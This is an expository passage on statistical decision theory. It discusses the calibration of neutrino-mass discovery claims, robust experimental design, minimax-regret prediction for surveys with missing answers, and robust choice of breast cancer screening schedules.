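The frequentist form of calibration uses the maximum risk instead of the average under the prior, and the maximum can be much larger. A central 90% interval for a mass leaves 5% of the posterior probability below its lower end, which is always above zero because a mass cannot be negative. If the true mass were zero, the interval would miss it in every experiment, so the maximum expected loss is 1, although the average under the prior is 0.1.

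As with the Hodges-Lehmann estimator, a bound on the maximum expected loss needs no prior, but an extreme configuration that nobody believes in can determine the bound. A rule with a low average loss can still fail badly in a case someone cares about, such as a mass of zero.

The worst case is also much harder to compute than the Bayesian average, which took 220 analyses. With ten values for each of the seven quantities, a grid has ten million configurations, and 220 simulations at each would require 2.2 billion analyses. Even then, the worst configuration might lie between grid points. Ashtari Esfahani and colleagues considered a full frequentist calibration too time-consuming because of the number of analyses required. With N analyses, the Bayesian average has a standard error of √(C(1 − C)/N) for a coverage C, regardless of the number of unknown quantities.

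Betancourt also describes an intermediate calculation that fixes the quantity of interest, here the mass, and draws only the others from the prior. Repeating this for several masses gives a curve of expected loss against mass, which would show the central interval's failure near zero.

### Nuisance parameters and large-sample formulas

Six of the seven quantities are nuisance parameters, which matter only because they affect the data. In a Bayesian analysis, the posterior for the mass averages over them, so uncertainty about the instrument widens the interval. The team also did not know how well the instrument would be calibrated, so before each simulation they drew both the expected blurring and the uncertainty about it at random, and the analysis used the values drawn.

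A common frequentist shortcut is the profile likelihood. For each candidate value of the quantity of interest, the analyst sets the nuisance parameters to the values that best fit the data. By Wilks's theorem, with enough data and a sufficiently regular model, twice the drop in log likelihood from its peak to the true value approximately follows a chi-square distribution. The analyst can therefore build a 95% interval for a single quantity without simulation, by keeping every candidate value for which twice the drop is below 3.84.

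The formula can be unreliable in small samples. With five measurements of one quantity and normal errors of unknown standard deviation, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 90% of the time. With 50 measurements, the coverage is 94.6%. This model has one nuisance parameter, and models with more structure usually need more data before the formula works. Betancourt therefore wants analysts to verify that they have enough data. He also warns against simplifying a model just so that the formula applies, because the resulting calibration may be exact for a model that describes the experiment badly. Collecting more data does not remove this danger, since a large sample can make small errors in the model matter.

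### Checking the posteriors with z-scores and shrinkage

The average loss can hide the reasons for a bad result. Betancourt suggests recording two numbers for each parameter in each simulation. The posterior z-score is the distance from the posterior mean to the true value in posterior standard deviations,

z = |posterior mean − θ| / posterior standard deviation,

and the posterior shrinkage measures how much the data narrowed the prior,

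s = 1 − posterior variance / prior variance.

A good experiment has shrinkage near 1 and small z-scores. If shrinkage is near 0, the data add little information about the parameter and the posterior stays close to the prior. High shrinkage with a large z-score is more dangerous, because the posterior is narrow but centered away from the true value. In the neutrino simulations, the prior standard deviation for the mass was at least 22 times the posterior one, so the shrinkage was at least 1 − 1/22², or about 0.998.

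If the simulation and the analysis use the same model and prior, the average of z² is exactly 1. This is because, given the data, the true value is distributed like a draw from the posterior, so its expected squared distance from the posterior mean is the posterior variance. A much larger average suggests faulty software or a mismatch between the two models. The average can be near 1 even when a few data sets lead to very confident errors, so Betancourt recommends plotting z against s for all the simulations. The plot cannot show whether the prior conflicts with reality, because every simulated true value is drawn from the prior.

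### The expected loss of claiming a discovery

The team claims that the mass is above zero only if a 90% highest-density interval excludes zero. The prior in the table makes this test pointless because it nearly rules out a mass of zero before any data arrive. The team therefore used another prior, with 10% of its probability below 0.005 eV and 10% above 0.1 eV. In 65 of 75 simulations with masses drawn from this prior, the interval excluded zero. For true masses above about 0.04 eV, it did so in all but two outlying simulations, where large uncertainty about the instrument's blurring contributed to the failure. In another 150 simulations with a mass of exactly zero, the rule led to a false claim 7% of the time.

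The 7% is a type I error rate, f, and the 65 out of 75, or 87%, is the power, t, averaged over the prior for masses above zero. Let p be the probability that the phenomenon is real, A the loss from a false claim and B the loss from missing a real phenomenon. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss is

(1 − p) f A + p (1 − t) B.

With p = 1/2, the rule's expected loss is 0.035A + 0.067B. Never making a claim has an expected loss of 0.5B, so the rule is better unless a false claim is more than about 12 times as bad as a missed discovery.

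Betancourt calls f the "false discovery rate", but statisticians normally use that name for the share of claims that are false,

(1 − p) f / [(1 − p) f + p t].

With f = 0.07 and t = 0.87, about 7% of claims are false if half the phenomena that scientists look for are real, but 42% are false if only one in ten is. Betancourt's table of claim rates also swaps f and 1 − f for the case where the phenomenon is absent, and his formula for the expected loss has the same error.

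In the frequentist version, the power depends on the true mass. It falls towards the type I error rate as the mass approaches zero, as it does for a treatment that is only slightly better, so the smallest power over all positive masses is useless as a guarantee. Betancourt concludes that one can usually calibrate a discovery claim only for phenomena above some size. Another option is to treat masses below a small threshold as zero.

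### Claiming an ordering

Two of the three masses are so close together that the team treats them as one, which leaves a lighter and a heavier mass. The lighter one accounts for 97.8% of the electron spectrum under the normal ordering and 2.2% under the inverted one. The team computes a posterior interval for this share. They claim the normal ordering if the interval contains 97.8% but not 2.2%, and the inverted ordering if it contains 2.2% but not 97.8%. Otherwise they make no claim. They ran at least 170 simulations for each length of experiment, assuming other evidence had limited the lightest mass to about 0.05 eV or less.

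| True ordering | Years of data | Correct claim | Wrong claim | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 45.6% | 0% | 54.4% |
| Inverted | 1 | 23.5% | 0% | 76.5% |
| Normal | 2 | 86.8% | 0% | 13.2% |
| Inverted | 2 | 21.8% | 0% | 78.2% |

A second year greatly improves the chance of identifying a normal ordering but does not help with an inverted one. These rates depend heavily on the assumed limit on the lightest mass. When the lightest mass is above about 0.08 eV, the rule rarely leads to a claim, so a prior that allowed larger masses would lower all the rates of correct claims.

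The team can adjust the credibility of the interval. A higher value does not simply make the rule stricter, because a wide interval may contain both 0.022 and 0.978, and a narrow one may contain neither. The team looked for values that minimised wrong claims and, subject to that, maximised correct ones. For two years of data, they first use a 98.5% interval. If it favours the inverted ordering, they check again with an 85.5% interval, because wrong claims of an inverted ordering start to appear at lower credibilities than wrong claims of a normal one.

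The study's formal loss for a given true ordering is 0 for a correct claim and 1 for anything else, so it treats a wrong claim and no claim alike. But the way the team chose the credibility implies that the two are far from equally bad. An alternative loss function could assign 1 to making no claim and K to a wrong claim. If the two orderings are equally likely and wrong claims never happen, the expected loss is then 0.65 after one year and 0.46 after two, compared with 1 for never making a claim.

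But the zeros in the table are uncertain because they come from fewer than 100 simulations per ordering. A rule with a 3% rate of wrong claims would produce none in 80 simulations about 9% of the time. The team also chose the credibilities using the same simulations, which tends to make the rates look better than they are. If the true rate of wrong claims were 1% for both orderings, with the same rates of correct claims, the expected loss after two years would rise by 0.01(K − 1). With K = 100, the expected loss would be 1.45, and the experimenters should stay silent. At a rate of 0.1%, it would be 0.56, and they should use the rule. They would need about 3,000 simulations per ordering without a wrong claim to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.1%.

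Particle physicists usually demand much stronger evidence before they announce a discovery. Their five-sigma standard corresponds to a false-claim probability of about 3 in 10 million. Simulation cannot easily verify that an analysis meets this standard, since it would take about 350 million simulated experiments to see 100 false claims. Ashtari Esfahani and colleagues suggest calibrated claims as a possible alternative.

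With these losses, minimising posterior expected loss would instead mean claiming the normal ordering if the posterior probability of the inverted one is below 1/K, and vice versa. This rule uses K directly and needs no search for the right credibility, but it requires the probability of the data under each ordering, averaged over that ordering's prior. Betancourt warns that such averages are very hard to compute and can change substantially with details of the prior that hardly affect the posterior for a parameter. An interval rule avoids that calculation, but its expected loss may be higher than necessary.

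### Errors that the simulations cannot reveal

As in the batch example, the calculated rates may be wrong if the model is misspecified. The team's more detailed simulator tests some of the analysis's simplifications, but the simulator and the analysis also share assumptions. In the ordering study, both use two masses although there are three, and both assume that errors in the measured energies are normal. If those errors had heavier tails, wrong claims could be more common than calculated, and running more of the same simulations would not reveal this.

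The team also has to recompute the rates whenever the plan changes. They recommend a 98.5% interval for a normal ordering after two years of data, but a 92.5% interval after one year. The claim rates also depend on the numerical algorithm, which showed signs of not fully converging in about a quarter of the ordering analyses. The team argues that the rates remain valid because they include the effects of these faults. This is reasonable if the experimenters would analyse the real data in the same way, though a better algorithm might allow more correct claims.

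Changing the model after seeing the data causes a more serious problem. Suppose the experimenters notice an unexpected bump in the real spectrum, add a source of background to explain it and then claim an ordering. The original simulations did not include this step, so their claim rates no longer apply. The second check with an 85.5% interval avoids this problem because the team specified it in advance and could include it in every simulation. In principle, the team could also simulate inspecting the data and every change that this might prompt. Betancourt thinks some tuning is almost impossible to avoid in practice, so he regards calibration more as a way to find bad procedures than as a guarantee for good ones.

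### Designing an experiment when the model may be wrong

Simulation can also help to choose between designs, but an error in the model can then lead to the wrong experiment as well as the wrong analysis. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that accounts for such errors. The usual Bayesian approach picks the design with the largest expected information gain, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The corresponding loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the experimenter's report assigns to the true parameter.

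In the robust version, an imagined opponent may replace the assumed joint distribution of parameters and data with any other within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence of it. The experimenter picks the design with the largest information gain in the worst case. The solution also changes the analysis, because the posterior under the worst-case process is proportional to

π(θ) p(y | θ)^α,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the opponent has more freedom. With yes-or-no data, this amounts to counting each observation as a fraction α of an observation. When α is close to 1, the value of a design is approximately its expected information gain minus (1 − α)/2 times the variance of log[π(θ | y)/π(θ)]. The method therefore penalises designs that are very informative in some cases and uninformative in others.

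One test of the method divides 100 people between two versions of a product, a and b, to estimate the success rate of each. The analysis assumes that the results have only binomial variation. In the simulations, the success rate in each experiment also fluctuates around its long-run value, so the results vary more than the analysis assumes. The error in the table is the root mean squared error of the estimated rates over 10,000 simulated experiments.

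| α | People given version a | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary method) | 41 | 0.106 |
| 0.527 | 33 | 0.091 |
| 0.278 | 18 | 0.075 |
| 0.147 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.011 | 0 | 0.120 |

Trusting the model less reduces the error by up to a third, but trusting it hardly at all makes the error larger than under the ordinary method. Part of the improvement comes from the analysis alone, since lowering α from 1 to 0.237 reduces the error from 0.109 to 0.090 even with randomly chosen designs. The ordinary posteriors are also badly overconfident, and lowering α brings coverage closer to the stated level. In a second test, which fits a straight line to data with occasional large errors, the best designs differ less, and their error falls only from 0.257 to 0.247.

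The design with the smallest error in the table, 0.071, gives nobody version a. That may be a good way to reduce the combined error in two estimates if the prior is already informative about version a. But a company using this design to choose between the versions would have to compare a measured rate with a prior guess. Its loss is the regret from choosing the worse version, which information gain does not measure. The company could easily be better off with the design from a rival method that Barlas and colleagues proposed in 2025. At the same α, that design gives version a to 39 people and has an only slightly larger error of 0.076.

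Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case can make designs too cautious, and they describe α as a subjective judgement about how far to trust the model. They leave open how to adjust it as data accumulate. In the test, they could see which α gave the smallest error because they had specified the true process themselves.

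## Predicting from a survey with missing answers: judging a rule outside its own model

A survey analyst cannot know what the people who refuse to answer would have said. In the usual model, they resemble the people who do answer, and a rule that works well under this assumption can do badly when it is false.

Suppose a city wants to predict how satisfied a bus passenger is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It surveys a random sample of passengers, and 80% of all passengers would respond if invited. That is a high response rate by current standards. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports that the rate for the main monthly US household survey fell from close to 90% to 67.1% in the decade to July 2025, and that rates for US election polls are often below 2%.

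The loss is the squared difference between the prediction a and the passenger's actual satisfaction y. The expected loss is Var(y) + (a − μ)², where μ is the mean satisfaction over all passengers. The prediction doesn't affect the first term, so the regret of a prediction rule is its mean squared error as an estimate of μ.

The obvious rule is to report m, the average of the K observed answers. It suits a model in which answers are missing at random, meaning here that responders and non-responders have the same mean. Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data*, study an alternative, the midpoint predictor, which does not need this assumption.

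### The interval and its midpoint

Let q be the share of passengers who would answer, μ₁ their mean satisfaction and μ₀ the mean among the rest. Then

μ = qμ₁ + (1 − q)μ₀.

The survey provides evidence about μ₁ but none about μ₀, which could be anything from 0 to 1. So μ must lie between

qμ₁ and qμ₁ + (1 − q).

The width of this interval is 1 − q, the share of missing answers. If 80% answer and their mean is 0.7, μ lies between 0.56 and 0.76, and inviting more passengers would not narrow the range.

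If the city knew the interval exactly, the prediction with the smallest maximum regret would be its midpoint, which is never more than (1 − q)/2 from the truth. The city has only m, so it uses

qm + (1 − q)/2.

This amounts to filling in every missing answer with 1/2.

The midpoint predictor's average over repeated samples is qμ₁ + (1 − q)/2, so its bias is (1 − q)(1/2 − μ₀). Its variance is q²/K times the variance of the responders' answers, which cannot exceed 1/4 on this scale. The bias depends only on the non-responders and the variance only on the responders, so a single process can make both as large as possible. This happens if half the responders answer 0 and half answer 1, while every non-responder would have answered 0, or every one 1. The maximum regret is therefore

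¼[q²/K + (1 − q)²].

The plain average has bias (1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀) and variance at most 1/(4K). The table shows each rule's largest mean squared error when q = 0.8 and K = 100.

| Processes considered | Average of observed answers | Midpoint predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers missing at random | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| All processes | 0.0400 | 0.0116 |

Under the missing-at-random model, the average's worst error is a quarter of the midpoint's. The midpoint reaches this worst error if every passenger has a satisfaction of 0, because the city then predicts 0.1. Over all processes, the midpoint has the smaller worst error. For example, if every responder answers 1 and every non-responder would have answered 0, the average is 1 but the true mean is 0.8, and surveying more people doesn't reduce the error.

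A larger sample does little for the midpoint predictor either, since its maximum regret never falls below 0.01. Twenty-five passengers who all answer would give the sample average that same maximum. Dominitz and Manski use this to compare a cheap survey with an expensive one that gets everybody to respond. If an answer costs 1 unit in the cheap survey and 5 in the expensive one, the expensive one has the lower maximum regret for any budget above

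(5 − 0.8² × 1)/0.2² = 109 units.

With 200 units, the city could buy 200 cheap answers, with a maximum regret of 0.0108, or 40 complete ones, with a maximum regret of 0.0063. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey gave similar advice in their 1954 review of Alfred Kinsey's study of male sexual behaviour. They thought interviewing one person who had refused was worth far more time and money than interviewing someone new.

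### Limiting how far non-responders can differ

Manski computed worst-case mean squared errors for yes-or-no answers when the analyst fixes the number of people invited, not the number who answer. The analyst therefore has to estimate the response rate. These are his results for 100 people invited. The "bounded" rows allow only processes in which the shares answering yes among responders and non-responders differ by at most 50 percentage points.

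| Rule | 20% answer | 50% answer | 80% answer | 90% answer | All answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, all processes | 0.1548 | 0.0620 | 0.0119 | 0.0048 | 0.0025 |
| Midpoint, bounded | 0.1548 | 0.0620 | 0.0119 | 0.0048 | 0.0025 |
| Average, all processes | 0.6151 | 0.2404 | 0.0387 | 0.0098 | 0.0025 |
| Average, bounded | 0.1719 | 0.0673 | 0.0132 | 0.0054 | 0.0025 |

The bound rules out half the conceivable differences between responders and non-responders but doesn't change the midpoint's worst case. In that case, half the responders say yes and all or none of the non-responders would, a difference of exactly 50 points, which the bound still permits. The average's worst case is a difference of 100 points, and excluding it cuts the average's largest error by about two-thirds when 80% answer.

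Fifty points is a very loose bound, and a slightly tighter one changes the comparison. By the formulas above, with 80% responding and 100 answers, the average has the lower maximum whenever the difference cannot exceed about 48 points. If the difference cannot exceed 20 points, the maximum is about 0.004 for the average and 0.011 for the midpoint.

The midpoint predictor does badly in that case because it ignores the bound. If μ₀ is within δ of μ₁ in either direction, the population mean lies between μ₁ − δ(1 − q) and μ₁ + δ(1 − q), and the midpoint of this narrower interval is μ₁. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, note that the midpoint estimate is then the conventional average. So an analyst who thinks that non-responders may differ modestly, in an unknown direction, should report the same estimate as one who believes answers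 are missing at random, but with a larger stated error. With a bound of 20 points, the root of the maximum mean squared error is 0.064, compared with 0.050 under the missing-at-random model.

### Acting on an estimate as if it were true

The reversal in the bus survey shows why Manski judges rules over the state space rather than the model space. He does so whether the model could be true, as missing at random could, or is a simplification that nobody believes. The statistician George Box wrote that all models are wrong but some are useful. Manski considers a model useful for a given decision if the rule it leads to performs acceptably across the state space, compared with what is achievable.

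Reporting the average is an example of what he calls as-if optimisation, in which the analyst picks a model, estimates its parameters and takes the action that would be best if the estimates were right. This is usually justified by the estimate's consistency, meaning that it approaches the true value as the sample grows, but that is guaranteed only if the model is right. If non-responders differ from responders, the average approaches μ₁, which can be as much as 0.2 away from μ. Even if the model is right, consistency does not determine the expected loss from 100 answers. For example, the 5% test and the success rule for choosing a treatment both find the better treatment as the sample grows, but the test has five times the maximum regret.

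An inconsistent rule can also be worth using. The midpoint predictor approaches the middle of the interval, which equals μ only if non-responders have a mean of exactly 1/2. But with 100 answers, its maximum regret over all processes is less than a third of the average's.

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who knew Wald personally, had doubts about as-if optimisation as early as 1944. His thesis, which gave econometrics its basis in probability, ends with a chapter on prediction. There he warns that first estimating a distribution and then deriving a prediction from the estimate "may not be very efficient". He proposes using Wald's theory instead to pick a minimax rule from the admissible ones. But he expects this to require "heavy algebra", and in his own worked example he goes back to estimating the distribution first.

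His colleagues did not take up the proposal. In the two volumes that set the direction of econometrics after the war, Manski finds one brief mention of Wald's theory, in a chapter by Tjalling Koopmans and William Hood. Koopmans and Hood preferred to supply estimates as "raw materials" that others could use for many different predictions. This division of labour is reasonable when the researcher does not know what decisions people will make, but it leaves nobody responsible for checking how well those decisions turn out.

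Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, dispute Manski's claim that econometrics never embraced decision theory. They reply that tests and estimates were part of Wald's theory from the start. In their view, a critic can fairly call the customary loss functions unsatisfactory, but can't fairly say that the customary methods have no basis in decision theory. This defence of the methods doesn't address Manski's argument about missing answers, which concerns the set of processes and not the loss function. Someone can choose a sound risk, such as mean squared error, and still minimise it over too small a set.

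### When different assumptions favour different actions

Researchers who doubt a model often repeat the analysis under other assumptions. Suppose the city will renew the bus operator's contract unless a rival would do better, and it knows passengers' mean satisfaction with the rival would be 0.5. In a very large survey about the current operator, 80% of passengers respond, and their mean satisfaction is 0.55. The city should renew if answers are missing at random, but if non-responders have a mean of 0.2, the overall mean is 0.48 and the city should switch.

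Manski objects that this kind of sensitivity analysis prescribes an action only when every assumption favours the same one. Here the better action depends on the non-responders, so the analysis doesn't settle the city's choice. Minimax regret prescribes renewing, because the overall mean could be anything from 0.44 to 0.64, and choosing wrongly could lower satisfaction by up to 0.06 if the city renews and up to 0.14 if it switches.

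The complaint is fair, but this answer depends on the criterion, so the disagreement is now about criteria rather than assumptions. If the city wanted the highest guaranteed satisfaction, it would switch, because the rival offers 0.5 for certain and the present operator might be at 0.44. Unlike the minimax calculation, the sensitivity analysis also gives the value at which the decision changes. The city should renew if the mean among non-responders is above 0.3, and a few follow-up interviews might settle whether it is.

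Dominitz and Manski recommend varying the assumptions for a different purpose, to choose the state space. An analyst can start with no assumptions about the missing answers and add stronger ones step by step, checking how much each narrows the interval and stopping when the next one isn't believable.

### Who decides what is possible

That procedure and its results depend on judgement. Dominitz and Manski accept that the state space is subjective and that the chosen action can change markedly with it. They describe two opposite errors of judgement, which are "incredible certitude", their name for strong conclusions from assumptions with little support, and a nihilism that throws away credible information.

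They put most uses of missing at random in the first group, although the assumption has serious defenders. The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that it becomes more plausible as researchers record more background variables, because these are then more likely to explain who responds. An analyst would compare responders and non-responders of the same age, sex and income. Manski replies that nothing guarantees this. If dissatisfied men and satisfied women refuse to respond, non-responders may resemble responders overall but differ from them within each sex. Rubin's collaborator Roderick Little concedes that the observed data usually cannot settle whether the assumption holds.

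A real poll illustrates how much the estimate depends on the choice. In the summer of 2024, the New York Times and Siena College interviewed 1,532 registered voters after trying to reach more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump. Dominitz and Manski calculate the following estimates of his support.

| Assumption about non-responders | Estimate | Root of maximum mean squared error |
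|---|---|---|
| Same preferences as responders | 54.4% | 1.3 points |
| Support for Trump up to 10 points lower than among responders | 49.5% | 5.1 points |
| Support for Trump between 30% and 70% | 50.1% | 19.7 points |
| None | 50.1% | 49.3 points |

The second assumption, which reflects a suspicion that supporters of the trailing candidate answer polls less often, reverses the lead. With no assumption, the estimate hardly depends on the poll responses, since it would have been 50.7% if every responder had chosen Trump and 49.3% if none had. This is close to Savage's objection that the minimax rule can ignore any amount of evidence, and switching to regret does not prevent this here.

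Armstrong and colleagues also describe a defence of minimising the maximum risk that Savage suggested. Suppose that people with very different priors must agree on a rule before they see the data. The maximum risk is the largest expected loss that any of them could foresee, so if it is small, none of them will think the rule a serious mistake. The defence works reasonably well for the bus survey, where the midpoint's typical error is at most 0.11. It fails for the poll without assumptions, because an error of 49 points is too large.

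Implausible worst cases can also lead to a questionable action. Manski uses data on young male offenders in Utah, where judges sent 11% to confinement and gave the rest other sentences. In the next two years, 23% of the confined offenders and 41% of the others committed no new offence. The missing answers are what each offender would have done under the other sentence. If these outcomes could take any values, the maximum regret is 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.55 for confining no one, so minimax regret favours confining everyone. This happens because judges confined so few offenders that confinement's effect on the others is almost unknown, and the rule in effect gives each missing outcome an even chance of success. That is a weak reason to confine every young offender, and the calculation leaves out the harm of confinement. A judge who knew anything about why some offenders had been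 confined would want a smaller state space.

Even with an agreed state space, finding the best rule is hard. As Manski explains, one has to average the loss over possible samples for each process, find the worst process for each rule, and then search over all rules. Nobody has an explicit formula for the minimax-regret rule with missing answers. The midpoint predictor is just a simple rule whose maximum regret Dominitz and Manski could derive. When everyone answers, it reduces to the sample average, which has a higher maximum regret than the Hodges-Lehmann estimator. Each entry in Manski's table took 50 million simulated surveys, 5,000 for each of 10,000 processes. Even so, the entry for the sample average is 0.0387, slightly below the true maximum of 0.04.

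## Choosing a breast cancer screening schedule: how a small change in the model changes the decision

The city with missing survey answers knew which assumption to doubt, but someone who simulates the whole course of a disease makes many assumptions and may not suspect any one in particular. One response is to keep the fitted model and check how each decision performs under every distribution close to it. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) applies this idea to breast cancer screening for healthy women. A planner has to choose the age of the first screen and the interval between screens, and needs a model because no trial could compare every combination.

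### Four states and forty schedules

The statistician Giovanni Parmigiani proposed the model in 1993. It has four states: disease-free, preclinical (a tumour without symptoms), clinical (a tumour with symptoms) and dead. A woman starts disease-free, may move to the preclinical and then the clinical state, and can die at any point. The model uses three random times: the age t_B at which a tumour appears, the further time t_C until it causes symptoms, and the age t_D at which she dies of something else. She reaches the clinical state if t_B + t_C < t_D and no screen finds the tumour first. The chance that a screen misses a tumour depends on her age.

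The loss for one woman is

L = 0.001 × (number of screens) + 1 if a tumour reaches the clinical stage undetected.

A missed cancer is therefore as bad as 1,000 screens. Watson and Holmes took this ratio from earlier work and do not try to justify it, although they say the best schedule depends heavily on it. The loss from a missed cancer is also the same at age 60 as at 85, and the loss function has no separate term for false alarms.

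The analysis used 2,000 posterior samples of the uncertain parameters, based on the HIP study, an early screening trial in New York. The schedules started at every second year of age from 55 to 69, with intervals of 9, 12, 15, 18 or 24 months. The paper gives the number of schedules as 32, but eight starting ages and five intervals make 40. The table lists the six schedules with the lowest expected loss, best first. The last column gives the number of screens for a woman who dies at 78 without ever having a tumour.

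| First screen | Interval | Screens by age 78 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 15 months | 16 |
| 55 | 15 months | 19 |
| 57 | 15 months | 17 |
| 61 | 15 months | 14 |
| 55 | 18 months | 16 |
| 59 | 18 months | 13 |

Most women never reach the clinical stage, so their only loss is about 0.016 for the screens. The rest have a loss of 1 or slightly more. Watson and Holmes find that the worst 10% or so of outcomes account for most of the expected loss. If one woman in ten had a missed cancer, for example, the cancers would add 0.1 to the expected loss and the screens only about 0.016. The expected loss then depends mainly on the probability of a fairly rare event, so a modest error in that probability changes the expected loss a lot.

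### The worst distribution nearby

Let π be the distribution that the model gives, after the data, for everything uncertain that affects the loss. In the screening study this includes a woman's three times. Suppose that the true distribution ν could be anything whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from π,

KL(ν, π) = Σ_θ ν(θ) log[ν(θ)/π(θ)],

is at most C. For a given action a, the planner wants to know the largest expected loss that any such ν allows.

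The answer uses a tilted version of π, which gives more weight to outcomes with a high loss:

π_λ(θ) = π(θ) exp(λL(a, θ))/Z,

where λ is positive and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π_λ into the definition of the divergence gives, for any ν,

KL(ν, π_λ) = KL(ν, π) − λ E_ν[L] + log Z.

A divergence is never negative, so

E_ν[L] ≤ (KL(ν, π) + log Z)/λ ≤ (C + log Z)/λ.

If we choose λ so that π_λ lies at divergence C, both inequalities become equalities for ν = π_λ. No other distribution within the limit has a higher expected loss, so the worst one is π_λ, which is proportional to the posterior times exp(λL). Economists had already used such neighbourhoods to study policies that still work if the model is somewhat wrong.

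In the simplest case, the loss is 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Tilting multiplies the odds of the loss by e^λ, and λ = 0.70 raises its probability to 0.02. The divergence is then

0.02 log(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 log(0.98/0.99) = 0.0139 − 0.0099 = 0.004.

So a divergence of 0.004 is enough to double the expected loss. If the probability starts at 0.10, a divergence of 0.008 raises it to 0.14.

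For small C there is a useful approximation. Watson and Holmes show that the worst expected loss initially rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the loss. The divergence is about λ²Var(L)/2, so the worst expected loss is approximately

E_π[L] + √(2C Var(L)).

When two actions have nearly equal expected losses, the one with the less variable loss is therefore better in the worst case.

The calculation is easy to do by simulation. The planner draws many outcomes from π, calculates the loss L of each, and weights each outcome in proportion to exp(λL). When λ is large, a few outcomes carry nearly all the weight and the result becomes unreliable.

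### How little it takes to change the schedule

In the screening study, a very small divergence changes the best schedule. The worst-case distributions contain more missed cancers, which favours more screening. As the divergence grows, starting at 55 soon has a lower worst-case expected loss than starting at 59.

This comparison evaluates each schedule under its own worst-case distribution. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, accept that this makes sense for evaluating a single action, but find it hard to accept for comparing schedules, because the planner's beliefs about the disease then depend on which schedule the planner is considering. Watson and Holmes also compare two schedules under the same distribution, tilted by the difference between the schedules' losses, and again find that the schedule starting at 59 stops being the best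 within a very small neighbourhood.

A made-up example shows how small the change can be. Suppose that starting at 55 instead of 59 gives every woman three more screens, which together add 0.003 to her loss, and catches an otherwise missed cancer in 28 of every 10,000 women. Starting at 59 then has the lower expected loss, by 0.0002. Starting at 55 becomes better if the true rate is more than 30 in 10,000, and the divergence between the rates of 28 and 30 in 10,000 is only 0.000007.

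Simulation error also matters when differences are this small. In 10,000 simulated lives, the number of women who benefit from the earlier start would typically vary by about five in either direction, which is more than the gap between 28 and 30. This noise may have affected the published ranking. Among schedules with 15-month intervals, starting at 59 ranks first, 55 second and 57 third, whereas a smooth curve with its lowest point at 59 would put 57 ahead of 55.

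### Averaging the worst outcomes

A planner can also examine bad outcomes without specifying a neighbourhood by using conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction q of outcomes. With 10,000 simulated lives and q = 0.05, it is the average of the 500 largest losses. At q = 1 it equals the expected loss, and as q approaches zero it approaches the largest possible loss, so lowering q gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

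Conditional value at risk comes from finance, where it is an alternative to value at risk, the loss that outcomes exceed only with probability q. Value at risk does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond that point are. If 4% of women have a missed cancer, the value at risk for q = 0.05 is only the loss from some screens, but the conditional value at risk is above 0.8.

Conditional value at risk is also a worst case over a neighbourhood of probability distributions. If an opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/q, they do the most damage by putting all the probability on the worst fraction q of outcomes. This limit applies to each outcome separately, whereas a limit on divergence lets the probability of a sufficiently rare outcome increase by a very large factor.

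Watson and Holmes suggest lowering q from 1 and noting where the action with the lowest expected loss stops being the best. If this happens at a q close to 1, the choice depends on giving the good outcomes their full weight. The screening schedules have loss distributions that look almost identical, but the conditional value at risk distinguishes the schedules by how bad their worst outcomes are.

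### Reweighting the outcomes at random

Tilting always makes the action under study look worse, but errors in a model need not, so Watson and Holmes also perturb the distribution at random, using a Dirichlet process centred on π. The planner takes m simulated outcomes and, instead of weighting each by 1/m, draws random weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to α/m. The planner then finds the action with the lowest expected loss under these weights, and repeats the procedure many times.

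A larger α keeps the random distributions closer to π. The reweighted average of a loss has variance Var(L)/(α + 1), about the same as an average over α + 1 independent outcomes. Averaged over all draws, each action keeps its original expected loss, so the action with the lowest average loss stays the same. But the share of draws in which each action is best depends on α.

In the screening study, the schedule that starts at age 59 with 15-month intervals is the most likely to be best only when α is large. Watson and Holmes give the threshold as 1,000 in one place and 10,000 in another. Below the threshold, the schedule most likely to be best is the one that starts at 59 with 18-month intervals, which has the highest expected loss of the six schedules.

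The rarity of missed cancers can explain this odd result. Suppose that screening every 15 months rather than every 18 means three more screens for each woman and catches an otherwise missed cancer in 32 women out of 10,000. The shorter interval has the lower expected loss, again by 0.0002. But under random reweighting, the share of women who benefit has a skewed distribution, usually below its average and occasionally far above it. With α = 1,000, the share falls below the break-even value of 0.003 in about 53% of draws, so the longer interval has the lower loss more often, even though its expected loss is higher. With α = 100 the figure is 71%, and with α = 10,000 it is 38%.

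Tilting favours an earlier start and more screens because it adds missed cancers, whereas random reweighting favours fewer screens because most of the random distributions contain fewer missed cancers than the model predicts. Counting how often an action is best also ignores how large its loss is when it isn't, so a planner who cares about expected loss should not switch to 18 months just because it is best in 53% of the draws.

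### A vaccine that looks better in the worst case

Another disagreement arises in a fictitious vaccination decision that Watson and Holmes take from the health economics literature. A health service can fund a vaccine against an infectious disease or continue current care, in which patients see a doctor and take ordinary medicines. The model has 28 uncertain parameters, and the loss combines money with years of healthy life, valued at £21,000 each.

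The status quo has a slightly lower expected loss, but its loss varies more because infections can lead to complications, hospital stays and deaths. Tilting makes vaccination the better choice at a very small divergence, but with random reweighting the status quo remains at least as likely to be best, even when α is small.

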